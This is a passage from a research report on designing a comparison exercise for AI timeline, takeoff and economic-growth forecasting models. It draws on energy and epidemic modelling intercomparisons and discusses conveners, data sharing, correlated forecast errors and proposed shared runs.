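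According to Huntington, studies that gave a believable account of how the energy system works did better than studies that tried to anticipate future markets, because market forecasts depended on too many uncertain assumptions. He offers no formal evaluation, and as a forum insider he may remember its successes best. Still, the finding is awkward for AI forecasting, since the press and most policymakers will want a date from the exercise.

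Huntington lists nine challenges for future studies, several of which concern the people involved more than the models. Users learn more from helping to identify the key results than from a briefing afterwards, but growing complexity makes them harder to involve. A study that tests a specific government proposal can make it look like a winner or a loser, and some policymakers then distrust all the participating models. When the Obama administration was preparing its Clean Power Plan, the forum therefore modelled a generic performance standard for power plants without trying to guess the final rules. Organisers of an AI exercise could likewise model computing power growing half as fast, rather than particular bills to slow AI development.

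The last challenge he describes is making the process permanent. He recommends leaders who know both the models and the policy issues and who favour no technology or policy. He would prefer that the owner of a participating model not lead, despite their valuable knowledge, because other teams are more likely to join if they expect fair treatment. He also asks the organisations that use models to pay for evaluation, including the teams' time, and to budget for it when they commission a model.

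### The workload of a recent study

*Policy implications of net-zero emissions* (Bistline, Binsted and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the forum's study number 37, which examined how the United States could bring its net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The organisers issued an open call for North American energy models, and the paper includes fourteen. The group settled its original scenarios in early 2022, then published a preliminary overview in 2023 and this paper in April 2025. Seven more technical papers cover topics such as electricity, transport and hydrogen.

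During the study, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. The organisers added runs that included the subsidies, but received results from only five of the fourteen models. Bistline and colleagues also note that the scenarios leave out other developments since 2022, including new projections of electricity demand from data centres.

AI forecasters could not work on that timetable. The AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model that December, so a three-year study would compare models their developers had already abandoned.

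None of the fourteen models comes from Stanford, which fits Huntington's advice on neutral hosts. However, the paper's lead author works at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and EPRI's model is among the fourteen. The paper names the institution behind each model, and in one case the funder, the US energy department's fossil energy office, so readers can look for signs of favouritism themselves.

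### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, recall that early in the pandemic, modelling teams studied different interventions under different assumptions, so officials had to decide on lockdowns without comparable evidence. The COVID-19 Hub started in December 2020, when vaccines were about to arrive, to give teams the same scenarios for roughly the next six months.

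Between 8 and 15 researchers from seven institutions, including Johns Hopkins University, Penn State, the National Institutes of Health and the US Geological Survey, coordinated the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. They met twice a week and ran a weekly hour-long call for all participants. Any team that could supply projections in the right form could join, and the Hub promised "minimal gatekeeping" in its online instructions. The number of teams grew from 5 at first to 17 by late 2022, partly because the Hub had added influenza, though each round had between 4 and 12.

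Each round usually had four scenarios. These typically combined two assumptions about the disease, such as how fast immunity fades, with two options for a decision, such as whether to offer vaccines to a new age group. The coordinators drafted the scenarios and revised them with the modelling teams and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) over one to three weeks, so teams could point out unclear wording before running them.

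For every scenario, place, week and outcome, a team submitted 23 quantiles, which are points on a probability distribution. A six-month projection of cases, hospitalisations and deaths under four scenarios, for fifty states and the whole country, comes to roughly 366,000 numbers (4 × 51 × 26 × 3 × 23). An AI submission covering five economic outputs for 15 years in three runs, with the same 23 quantiles, would contain only 5,175 numbers, so almost all the work would be in producing them.

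The Hub later also asked each team for 100 complete simulated paths, because separate quantiles for each week don't show when an outbreak peaks. AI forecasts have the same problem. Separate distributions of dates for 20 percent and 90 percent automation don't show how long the step between them takes, because a late start could go with either a short or a long takeoff. Organisers who want to measure takeoff therefore need complete paths from each team.

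After submitting their first projections, teams discussed one another's results on a call, where a facilitator drew out quieter participants. They could then revise their projections before publication. The coordinators combined the projections, reported to health authorities and put everything on a public website. A round took about five weeks from scenario design to release. After the omicron variant appeared, the Hub published projections on 31 December 2021 and replaced them 11 days later.

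In under three years the Hub completed 17 rounds on COVID-19 and published 14 of them. Omicron made one of the other three obsolete before it was released. Loo, Chinazzi and colleagues (2024) report in *Preface* that 30 models had taken part by June 2024, across COVID-19, influenza and a third respiratory virus.

### What teams gained

Funding mattered more for keeping teams in the Hub than for getting them to join. When the Hub launched, its coordinators and many modellers worked without funding. The CDC later provided the largest share of the money, and the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health gave further grants. Loo and colleagues conclude that a project of this size is possible only with substantial dedicated funding.

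An earlier COVID-19 comparison of 17 models relied on "mostly unfunded" time, according to *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*. Its organisers limited the study to four workplace interventions because each additional one would have required long computing times or extensive changes for some models, which would have discouraged those teams from taking part.

Modellers who work unpaid at first do so in an emergency, and some AI researchers think their field is in one. *Economists, mobilize*, a blog post by METR researcher joelbkr, compares economists' attitude to AI with the complacency he met in March 2020. People who share that view might join a first round for little or no money. An academic economist who expects AI to add a tenth of a percentage point to growth has no such reason to join, so an unpaid exercise would probably attract mostly people with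 short timelines.

Both projects gave teams publications. The EMF 37 paper has 36 authors with 22 affiliations, and the Hub's participants wrote a special issue of the journal *Epidemics*. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) has more than eighty authors. Being one of so many authors does little for a young researcher's career, which is one reason for separate papers on narrower topics with fewer authors. Publication would also attract some AI teams more than others. Economists need journal articles, but the AI Futures Project and METR publish much of their forecasting on their own sites and would gain less from a journal article.

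Access to decision-makers was a stronger attraction. In November 2021, the federal committee on vaccines used the Hub's ninth round when it recommended vaccinating children aged 5 to 11. In 2022, it used later rounds when it recommended boosters for most adults instead of only those at high risk. CDC staff had helped choose the questions, so the results matched decisions the agency faced.

No public body has an equivalent role in AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because they can rarely learn from a forecast how their own choices would change the outcome. A convener should therefore recruit an institution that will use the results before inviting the teams. A central bank or finance ministry would suit the economic models, and a government AI institute would suit the takeoff models.

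Modellers also wanted to see how they compared with their peers. A few years before COVID-19, modellers of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo formed a coordination group without any agency asking them to. *The opportunities and challenges of an Ebola modeling research coordination group* describes the benefits as seeing unpublished results early and duplicating less work. At the Energy Modeling Forum, some government participants changed the price response in their own energy models after discussing it with other analysts. US government economists learned that the model they had used to estimate the cost of cutting emissions was close to the average of ten models, which helped them answer the charge that they had picked a low estimate.

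AI teams could get the same protection. A team that forecasts an automated coder by 2029 now has to defend that date by itself. If other teams' models gave similar dates when run on the same inputs, critics would have to dispute the inputs.

### What wore teams down

The main burden on teams was rerunning their models. In every round of the Hub, they had to adapt their models to new scenarios and a changing pandemic, and do many test runs before the final one. Teams that couldn't produce projections for a round generally kept coming to the calls, which suggests that they valued the contact with other teams. At the Hub's only in-person workshop, held after 21 months, the organisers noticed that participants especially appreciated the chance to talk about research, because operations had taken up most of their earlier meetings.

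In *Improving modelling for epidemic responses*, 27 British epidemic modellers report stress, exhaustion, insecure contracts and inadequate rewards, and recommend depending less on a few key people. A year later, fourteen participants reviewed progress in *Improving modelling for epidemic response* and still found unsustainable working practices and too little funding between emergencies. These were small groups of volunteers, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. But AI forecasting depends on even fewer people. joelbkr describes expert groups like METR as in a "frankly insane state of triage", with basic questions unanswered. If one person maintains a model, an exercise every two months could stop all other work on it.

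Teams also risk embarrassment. Huntington describes how a formal audit can turn hostile when the modeller feels "picked upon" and the auditor suspects the modeller of holding something back. He also advises teams to do hindcasts privately, because in a group they would compete to reproduce the known history, and modellers can adjust a model arbitrarily until it fits. Both worries seem justified for AI, where very different curves fit METR's task horizons about equally well. But outsiders learn nothing from a hindcast that stays private, so organisers could ask each team to run the test privately first and publish the result, with any adjustments, only in the final report.

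A team's model can be compared with others even if the team stays out of an exercise. The economist Richard Tol judged ten energy models on past European climate policy without access to any of them. He fitted statistical formulas to their published results and concluded that models often used by the European Union tended to do worse than others. A team that takes part in an exercise can at least correct a misreading of its work before publication.

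The Hub lets teams revise their results after seeing the others, which reduces the risk of embarrassment. This may also draw outlying teams towards the middle, although each team decides whether to change anything. If the organisers of an AI exercise also publish the original runs, readers can see any such drift.

### FrontierMath and the call for independence

Sarma and colleagues want universities, governments and civil society groups to share the work of validation so that it stays independent of the AI companies. Their main example of what goes wrong without that independence involves Epoch AI, which would be an obvious convener on technical grounds.

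Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not been told about this arrangement, and it became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced the performance of its o3 model. The failure to tell contributors and OpenAI's access to the answers both damaged trust, but they don't show that o3's score was wrong or that Epoch's forecasts favour OpenAI.

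The convener of a forecasting exercise would hold similar confidential information, because it would see each team's forecasts before publication and know the shared inputs early. An AI company that saw this information could prepare its public response, or lobby over an input that made its products look dangerous. Organisers should therefore bar sponsors from seeing unpublished submissions, state who can see them, and publish every funding agreement before inviting teams.

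Funders independent of AI companies could still have conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, for example, published Cotra's and Davidson's models, so it has a stake in how they fare. It has also given grants to Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Having several funders each pay a minority share would be safer than relying on one large grant.

### Possible conveners

In the table below, the entries on skill and standing are judgements based on what each organisation has published.

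| Possible convener | Own model in the field | Main funders | Technical skill | Standing with economists and AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | *GATE* and the Direct Approach | Grants and commissioned work, including OpenAI's for FrontierMath | Very high; has also coded Davidson's model | Strong with AI researchers, moderate with economists |
| METR | Kwa's model, and the horizon data that others use | Mostly donations; AI companies give it access to their systems | Very high in measurement | Strong with AI researchers, growing with economists |
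| AI Futures Project | AI Futures Model | Donations and grants | High, in a small team | Well known in AI, weak with economists |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None, but it runs surveys and tournaments | Mostly philanthropic grants | High in collecting forecasts, lower in modelling | Good with both |
| RAND | None in this comparison | Client work, gifts and grants | Broad, with little published modelling of AI timelines | Strong with policymakers, moderate with both groups |
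| Anthropic Institute | Korinek and colleagues' economic model | Anthropic | High in economics, with access to company data | Good with economists; rival AI companies may distrust it |
| University centre | Depends on the centre | Grants, gifts and public money | Depends on the centre | Strong with economists, variable with AI researchers |
| Public body | Usually none, though the OECD has published estimates | Taxes | Varies widely | Good with economists, variable with AI researchers |

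Nearly all the most skilled organisations have a model of their own to defend. METR also has a narrower conflict. It produces data that several models use as input, so as convener it would have to judge complaints about its own data. A university would not necessarily be neutral either. For example, the MIT Stone Center's comparison of productivity estimates includes the work of Acemoglu, who helps to direct the centre.

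Public bodies are better suited to paying for the exercise and using its results than to running it. The CDC did this for the Hub, while researchers elsewhere coordinated it. Governments change their priorities quickly. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts two American speeches at international AI summits. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. An exercise housed in one government could lose its funding, or have its scenarios rewritten, after an election.

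Bommasani proposes NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, as a place for scientists to form a consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money but thinks it can manage the conflict of interest, as it does when researchers review one another's papers. NeurIPS would be a good place for teams to meet but a weak host for a comparison of economic models, since most of its members are not economists. The exercise should also aim to explain disagreement rather than reach consensus.

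Bommasani also considers the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The report took a team of over a hundred people many months, and he argues against adding to their workload. The same objection applies to asking the report's staff to run a model comparison, although they could cite the comparison's results.

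### A neutral host with borrowed expertise

A host without its own model has the best chance of convincing teams that it will treat them equally, but it may not notice when a team has misinterpreted a shared input. Hadshar's work with the Forecasting Research Institute shows that outsiders can do a lot with simple compute-based models, though they would have more trouble with *GATE*.

Rotating the chair among modelling teams would provide chairs with modelling skill and give each team a turn. But the first chair would set the definitions, and later chairs would be reluctant to change them because the results would no longer be comparable with earlier rounds. With six teams and one round a year, the last team would wait five years to chair, and its model might no longer exist by then.

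Alternatively, an organisation with its own model could host the exercise and let another group run that model. Epoch AI has shown that one group can run another's model, since it coded and ran a version of Davidson's. If Epoch hosted, another group would run *GATE* and answer for its results. The host then couldn't quietly adjust its own model after seeing the other submissions, but it could still choose scenarios that suit its model, and that choice probably affects the results more. A host that prescribed computing power and left wages out of the reported outputs would favour *GATE* over most economists' models.

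The best hosts are probably a university centre with no forecast of its own and the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger, who led the survey of economists, has also been the institute's research director, so it already has links to both groups. The two hosts would hold the money and the submissions and have the final say on the summary. A technical group from the modelling teams would write definitions and check submissions. Its chair could rotate, because a chair with no control over the scenarios or the summary could do little to favour one model.

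Coordinating the exercise would take considerable work. The Hub needed at least eight coordinators, although part-time staff could run an AI exercise with one or two rounds a year. Two hosts could also disagree, so they would need to settle in advance who decides.

### Private data from AI companies

AI companies hold evidence that would narrow some of the widest disagreements between the models. Sarma and colleagues list internal measures of productivity, records of changes to code, and analyses of the research process. Other examples are how companies divide computing power between experiments, training and customers, and the unpublished ratings behind Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own research.

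Companies have reason to withhold data on automation, because a firm that reports rapid automation while its rivals stay silent may attract regulators and bad publicity. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They suggest voluntary industry commitments or government-brokered agreements, and possibly a trusted consortium to receive the data. The convener of a comparison could fill that role. Companies would complete the same form by the same date, and the convener would release nothing until all had done so.

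Averages protect confidential figures only if enough companies contribute. If two firms report and the convener publishes the mean, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. With three firms, each can work out the average of its two rivals. Publishing a range would be worse, because the lowest and highest values are individual firms' figures. A reasonable minimum would be five contributors, with averages rounded. Only about five companies train AI systems at the frontier, so one refusal could stop publication.

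A company could also do a calculation in-house and publish only the result. The returns to research, $r$, would suit this because they are a ratio of two growth rates. If a company's software efficiency grew at 1.2 a year in logarithms and its research input grew at 1.0, it could publish an $r$ of 1.2 without revealing either rate. Modellers' forecasts depend heavily on $r$, and the companies are best placed to measure it. The convener would first have to decide whether research input includes computing.

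Outsiders would still need some way to check the number. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up research comes from staff at frontier companies, who have incentives to emphasise the speed-up. They also describe how the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could recalculate a sample of the figures at each company.

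The convener would also have to give every team the same data. If the Anthropic Institute's economists used company records that other teams could not see, nobody could tell whether their results differed because of the model or the data. The economists should submit at least one run on the shared data. Companies could have a few weeks to remove trade secrets from a draft, but should not be able to veto results. They should agree to these terms in writing before they see any forecasts, since a company that dislikes the results will have the strongest reason to withdraw its data.

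## Agreement among forecasts that share sources

Organisers would look for results on which the models agree, and agreement is good evidence when the teams have worked separately. But AI forecasters often take numbers, and sometimes whole frameworks, from one another, so several forecasts can repeat the same mistake. Cunningham lists the key assumptions behind most of the fourteen growth forecasts in his compilation, which makes much of the borrowing easy to trace.

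### One framework behind half of the growth forecasts

Four of the fourteen entries put AI's contribution below 0.3 percentage points a year: Acemoglu (0.07), the Penn Wharton Budget Model (0.15), the International Monetary Fund (0.2, for Europe) and the European Central Bank (0.29, for the euro area). Cunningham reports that the IMF and ECB economists both used Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton group builds on it too, so these three estimates don't independently confirm his.

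The IMF economists also used almost the same inputs as Acemoglu: 19.9 percent exposure, 23 percent adoption and a 27 percent saving on labour costs. With a labour share of 57 percent, these give a total gain of 0.7 percent, the same as in his 2024 draft. The IMF's total for Europe is about 1 percent, but over five years rather than Acemoglu's ten. Most of the gap between 0.07 and 0.2 percentage points a year therefore comes from the shorter period.

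The ECB economists did more of their own work. They had GPT-4 rate 16,937 tasks in 220 occupations and adjusted the result for each country's readiness to use AI. Their ten-year total is 2.9 percent, about four times Acemoglu's.

The Penn Wharton group made its own estimate of exposure, 40 percent of GDP, but took the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, 23 percent, from the computer vision study that Acemoglu had used. Aghion and Bunel think falling costs will raise that share to about 50 percent within the decade. If they are right, the estimates from Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton would all roughly double, to about 0.15, 0.43 and 0.33 percentage points. The fact that all three use 23 percent is not evidence for that figure, because none of them measured it.

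Some borrowing is harder to see. Cunningham describes the OECD economists' method as a novel framework, but they write in the abstract of a newer version of their paper that the first of the method's two steps follows Acemoglu. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) quotes this abstract in *奇跡か伝説か?*. A later OECD estimate extends the same method to the other G7 countries. In all, seven of the fourteen entries use some form of Acemoglu's framework.

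Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) borrowed a result instead of a method for their forecast. They calculate that AI could leave GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, which the compilation lists as 2.5 points a year. They model how a productivity gain spreads between industries and into investment, but they assume the gain itself, 1.5 points a year. Cunningham traces this assumption to Goldman Sachs and to Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. It is at the top of the 0.5 to 1.5 point range that the BIS economists found in the literature. Their forecast helps in judging the effects of a productivity gain, but it is not evidence that the gain will be 1.5 points.

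Forecasters can also share an assumption that would not appear in any list of parameters. Cunningham (2025) objects in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both in effect assume that AI will not get better. Aghion and Bunel do let AI get cheaper, but their formula leaves out tasks that it learns to do later.

Agreement between two compilations isn't independent confirmation either if they share sources. AI Frontiers found nearly the same range of forecasts as Cunningham, but its chart uses estimates from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, Acemoglu, the OECD, and Korinek and Suh, all of which Cunningham also lists.

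### Borrowing among the AI models

Timeline and takeoff modellers borrow at least as much. Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* both start from Cotra's training requirement, and *GATE* bases its range for that requirement, $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ effective FLOP, on her distribution. *GATE* also follows Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) on the physical limit to hardware efficiency and uses his estimate of the returns to hardware research. One of its three rough arguments for the limit on software efficiency compares Davidson's median training requirement with Cotra's estimate of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. An error in Cotra's work could therefore enter *GATE* in more than one place.

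Kwa's model for METR is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. He took its parameter values from other timelines models and from asking people. His path for computing power is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and approximates the AI Futures Model's path after 2030. He concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. Comparing the two models is a fair test of the parts he removed, such as the task horizon, but it can't reveal an error in the computing path, which he kept.

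Many forecasters also rely on METR's task horizons, including the AI Futures Project, Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli, and people who forecast without a formal model. For example, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats the steadiness of METR's trend as a reason to expect full automation of AI research by 2033, but gives more weight to other evidence from 2025 that points to later dates.

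| Forecast | What its developers borrowed | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's framework; the computer vision study behind his 23% | Their own exposure and savings figures; falling costs |
| ECB | Acemoglu's framework | Task ratings by GPT-4; adjustments for each country |
| IMF | Acemoglu's framework and values close to his for three inputs | Five-year period; effects of regulation |
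| OECD | First step of the method from Acemoglu | Links between industries |
| Penn Wharton | Acemoglu's framework; the 23% | Exposure of 40%; savings that grow over time |
| BIS | Productivity gain from Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues | Effects on industries, investment and inflation |
| Direct Approach | Trends from Epoch's own data | Training requirement from a scaling law |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Training requirement from Biological Anchors | Feedback from automation to research |
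| *GATE* | Training requirement from Cotra; hardware limit and returns from Davidson; Epoch's data | Planner that chooses investment |
| AI Futures Model | METR's task horizons | Difficulty factor; AI's skill at choosing research |
| Kwa's model | Structure from the AI Futures Model; parameters from several models; computing path | Automation curve without task horizons |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's task horizons; OpenAI's spending forecasts | Rule that ties horizon growth to computing |

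The table leaves out contact between the modellers. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil and Korinek for feedback on his report. These five worked on Biological Anchors, the AI Futures Model, *GATE* and one of the main economic models, most of which did not yet exist when they commented. Their comments presumably improved the report, but the exchange may also have helped to spread one way of setting up the problem, in which some quantity of effective compute is enough for full automation.

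### What correlated errors do to an average

The Direct Approach, the 2025 update of Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model all give dates between late 2028 and 2032, and Cunningham gives 2034 as *GATE*'s date for full automation. These dates have a standard deviation of only about two years, although the milestones differ.

The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on the correlation between the models' errors, $\rho$ (not the substitution parameter $\rho$ in the takeoff models). The correlation is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated, and 1 if the models always have the same error as each other. If each error is the sum of a part that all the models share and an independent part, $\rho$ is the shared part's fraction of the error variance.

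Suppose $n$ models forecast the same date. Their errors average zero, each with standard deviation $s$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average combines $n$ variances of $s^2$ with $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho s^2$, divided by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

With $m$ independent models, the variance would be $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

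$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Eight models at $\rho = 0.6$ are equivalent to 8/5.2, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, about 1.7 here. A ninth would raise it from 1.54 to 1.55. A ninth model whose errors were uncorrelated with the others' would raise it to about 2.5, but only if the organisers gave it 39 percent of the weight instead of one ninth.

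Nobody can estimate $\rho$ for these models yet. Weather forecasters can compare their models' errors over thousands of days, but the AI milestones have not happened, and each will happen only once. The spread of the dates doesn't reveal $\rho$ either. A shared error moves all the dates together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the expected variance of the dates around their own average is only $s^2(1-\rho)$. Eight dates with a standard deviation of two years are consistent with any of these cases:

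| Assumed $\rho$ | Typical error of one model | Effective number of models | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 8 | 0.7 years |
| 0.6 | 3.2 years | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| 0.9 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 6.0 years |

A hindcast would provide some errors to compare, but very few about research automation, the part that matters most, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Errors in forecasts of next year's spending or task horizons could be measured soon, but they might be correlated quite differently from errors in forecasts of full automation.

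Even without knowing $\rho$, organisers could publish a table like this one to show readers how much the conclusion depends on it. They could also run a joint simulation, for example by drawing one training requirement from Cotra's range and giving it to Biological Anchors, Davidson's model and *GATE* together, while drawing each model's other inputs separately. After thousands of draws, the correlation between the three dates would show how strongly the shared input links them. The result would be a rough guide to $\rho$ and not an estimate of it, because the test wouldn't detect a mistake in an equation that all three models share.

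### Other routes to a false consensus

The choice of participants can largely determine the result. Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts of AGI, Korinek and Suh's and *GATE*, so an exercise open only to existing models would include many economists who expect modest effects and very few who model full automation. The timeline models would probably have the opposite problem, since people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to build a timeline model. Organisers should therefore invite people with the underrepresented view in each group and not require them to have a model. A critic like titotal could choose parameters for somebody else's model and explain the choice. For new models, Cunningham suggests sponsoring a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write short, explicit forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling. This would help most if the students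 didn't all start from Acemoglu's formula.

Teams' forecasts can also converge once they see one another's results. If every team moves its date halfway to the group's average, the spread halves and the average stays the same, so the forecasts look twice as certain although nobody has learned anything. The convener could preserve the original spread by collecting sealed first submissions and opening them all at once. Sealing can't undo borrowing from before the exercise, so each team should also state the source of every important input and equation. *GATE* already lists the sources of its inputs in an appendix, which would be a good template. The convener could turn these statements into a published lineage like the table above.

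Dropping outliers can remove the only forecasts that rest on different assumptions. One common rule excludes any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. Applied to Cunningham's list, with midpoints for entries that give a range, it removes two forecasts, 18 points from Korinek and Suh and 30 from *GATE*. Organisers should exclude a result only for an error they can name, such as a wrong unit. Teams whose results are far from the rest should get a dissent section in the main summary to explain, in their own words, which assumption separates them from the others.

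Readers may also mistake the range of the models' results for a probability interval. If the median dates run from 2028 to 2034, the true date could still fall outside those years, because each median is the middle of a wide distribution. A modeller's own uncertainty can be wider than the model's distribution. In Davidson's simulations, the middle 80 percent of takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years, and he widened that range to between 0.3 and 20 years to allow for what his model leaves out. An exercise should publish each team's full distribution and ask every team how likely the true answer is to lie outside the range of all the central estimates.

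A single headline median hides the most. With the same midpoints, and ignoring the fact that the entries measure different quantities, the median of Cunningham's fourteen forecasts is 0.7 points a year. It is that low largely because half the entries come from one framework. Showing the results by family makes this visible:

| Family | Forecasts | Added growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's framework | 7 | 0.07 to 1.3 |
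| Goldman Sachs, Baily and colleagues, and the BIS | 3 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Full automation (Korinek and Suh, *GATE*) | 2 | 18 to 30 |
| Sources not traced (McKinsey, Tytell) | 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Counting each family once would not give a better headline number, because the result depends on which families are included. The median of the family medians is about 0.55 if McKinsey and Tytell each count as a family, but 2.5 if the organisers leave those two out because their sources are unknown. Grouping the forecasts into families is also a matter of judgement. For example, Korinek is an author in two families, and Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues made separate calculations. Organisers should show the families side by side and publish no overall median.

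These safeguards rest on judgement, and some would burden teams. A lineage takes time to write, and a team that admits to copying a parameter may look more careless than one that copied it without saying so. Requiring a lineage from every team would reduce that disadvantage.

### When the evidence favours some models

A summary that shows only disagreement can mislead as badly as one that shows a false consensus. Later data have made some inputs obsolete, such as the slow algorithmic progress Cotra assumed and the spending forecasts in Hadshar's study. Giving dates based on those inputs the same prominence as dates based on current data would present a disagreement that the evidence has largely settled. AI Frontiers similarly argues that growth forecasts differ because of three assumptions whose predictions researchers can already test.

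Forecasts can share sources and still be sound. Many modellers use METR's task horizons because no better series exists, and forecasts that avoided them would be more independent but probably worse. Goldman Sachs, Baily and colleagues, Korinek and Suh, and the BIS economists all mention that the computing power behind leading AI systems doubles about every six months. They probably rely on overlapping data, but that doesn't make the figure wrong. A model derived from another can also provide new evidence. Kwa's model reaches a date in the early 2030s without assuming an accelerating task horizon, which is the part of the AI Futures Model that critics most doubt.

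Disagreement is also useful to people who oppose action. A company that opposes regulation could quote only the dissent section, even if few teams had signed it. Organisers can make this harder by printing how many teams support each position and the evidence against it.

They should also say when data contradict an assumption, name the data, and let the team update its model before the summary comes out. The same standard must apply to every family of models. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, which counts against any forecast that assumes it will stand still. Acemoglu's low growth figure could still prove close if firms adopt AI slowly, because that would partly offset the error in his assumption about capability. They should therefore judge his assumption and his forecast separately in the summary, and do the same for models that predict a fast takeoff.

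## A design for the AI exercise

Each of the eight cases did part of what an AI intercomparison would need to do. In each, the teams or forecasts shared something but disagreed about something else.

| Case | What they shared | Where they still differed |
|---|---|---|
| Three productivity estimates | One formula | Inputs, and what each input measured |
| Two compute-based models run on tournament forecasts | Spending and algorithmic progress | Training requirement |
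| Task-horizon models | METR's data | Shape of the curve, and the milestone |
| Research-feedback papers | One growth equation | What counts as research input, and whether computing limits it |
| Economic forecasts under AI scenarios | Assumptions about AI in 2030 | Adoption, and the effect on growth |
| Repeated analyses and electricity models | Data or inputs | Choices that the instructions left open |
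| Energy and epidemic comparisons | Scenarios and output formats | Equations, by design |
| Published growth forecasts | Borrowed methods and numbers | How much work AI can automate |

The cases also suggest different designs. With the same inputs, four electricity models came within 0.3 percent of one another on total cost, but the median years of two compute-based models moved further apart. Energy modellers take years over a study, while epidemic modellers finish a round in about five weeks. An AI exercise can't copy any one case entirely, so some of its design has to rest on judgement.

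### Six runs

The protocol keeps the two compulsory tiers (each team's own forecast and a few shared inputs) and adds four tests. The last column shows which choices were tested in a case and which are judgement.

| Run | What teams change | What it isolates | Which models can run it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | Nothing | The real range of beliefs | All | Evidence |
| Shared path | Growth of computing power and algorithms | Differences that remain with common inputs | Timeline and takeoff models; economic models after a conversion | Evidence for computing, judgement for algorithms |
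| Halved growth | Computing grows half as fast from January 2028 | How much progress depends on computing | Same as the shared path | Judgement |
| Feedback off | AI's help with research stays at its present level | Acceleration that comes from AI doing research | Davidson's model, *GATE*, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model | Evidence |
| Tenfold jump | Effective compute rises tenfold once | How strongly AI's abilities respond to effective compute | Timeline and takeoff models | Judgement |
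| Hindcast | Data stop at the end of 2024 | Near-term accuracy and coding errors | Any model with outputs that analysts can check for 2025 and 2026 | Evidence for doing it, judgement on scoring |

Researchers have measured the growth of computing power fairly well. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation behind leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Tadepalli's central value is 2.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold, and Kwa's note for METR assumes fivefold, a range of 0.4 to 0.7 orders. A reasonable path for the models to share would be 0.6 orders a year for computing and 0.5 for algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing could feasibly stay on trend until 2030, but any number for later years is a guess.

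Organisers also need to say what "computing power" covers. Kwa uses a single series for training and research, and it grows only 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Over three years, 2.6-fold annual growth multiplies computing power by about 18, while fivefold annual growth multiplies it by 125. The shared path should set one growth rate for both uses, because neither Kwa's model nor the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model separates them.

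*GATE* is hard to run at the shared growth rate of computing power, because its planner chooses how much to invest. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) had a similar problem in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, when they wanted to vary productivity growth in the same way across six models. The models represented technology so differently that they had no common parameter. Gillingham and colleagues therefore fixed the change in output per person and asked each modelling team to adjust its own parameters until its model produced that change. *GATE*'s developers could likewise raise the cost of expanding chip production until the planner's computing power grows at the shared rate.

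Most economic models can't take a path for computing power as an input. Organisers could run the takeoff models first, convert the fastest and slowest results into yearly paths for the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, and give both paths to the economists. Korinek and colleagues already compare their extreme scenario with Davidson's model and *GATE*, so the link would be familiar to economists.

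In the halved-growth run, computing growth falls from about fourfold a year to twofold. The 2028 date comes from the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues derived from OpenAI's spending forecasts. The run has no specified cause for the slowdown, but Epoch AI names several possible ones, including a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

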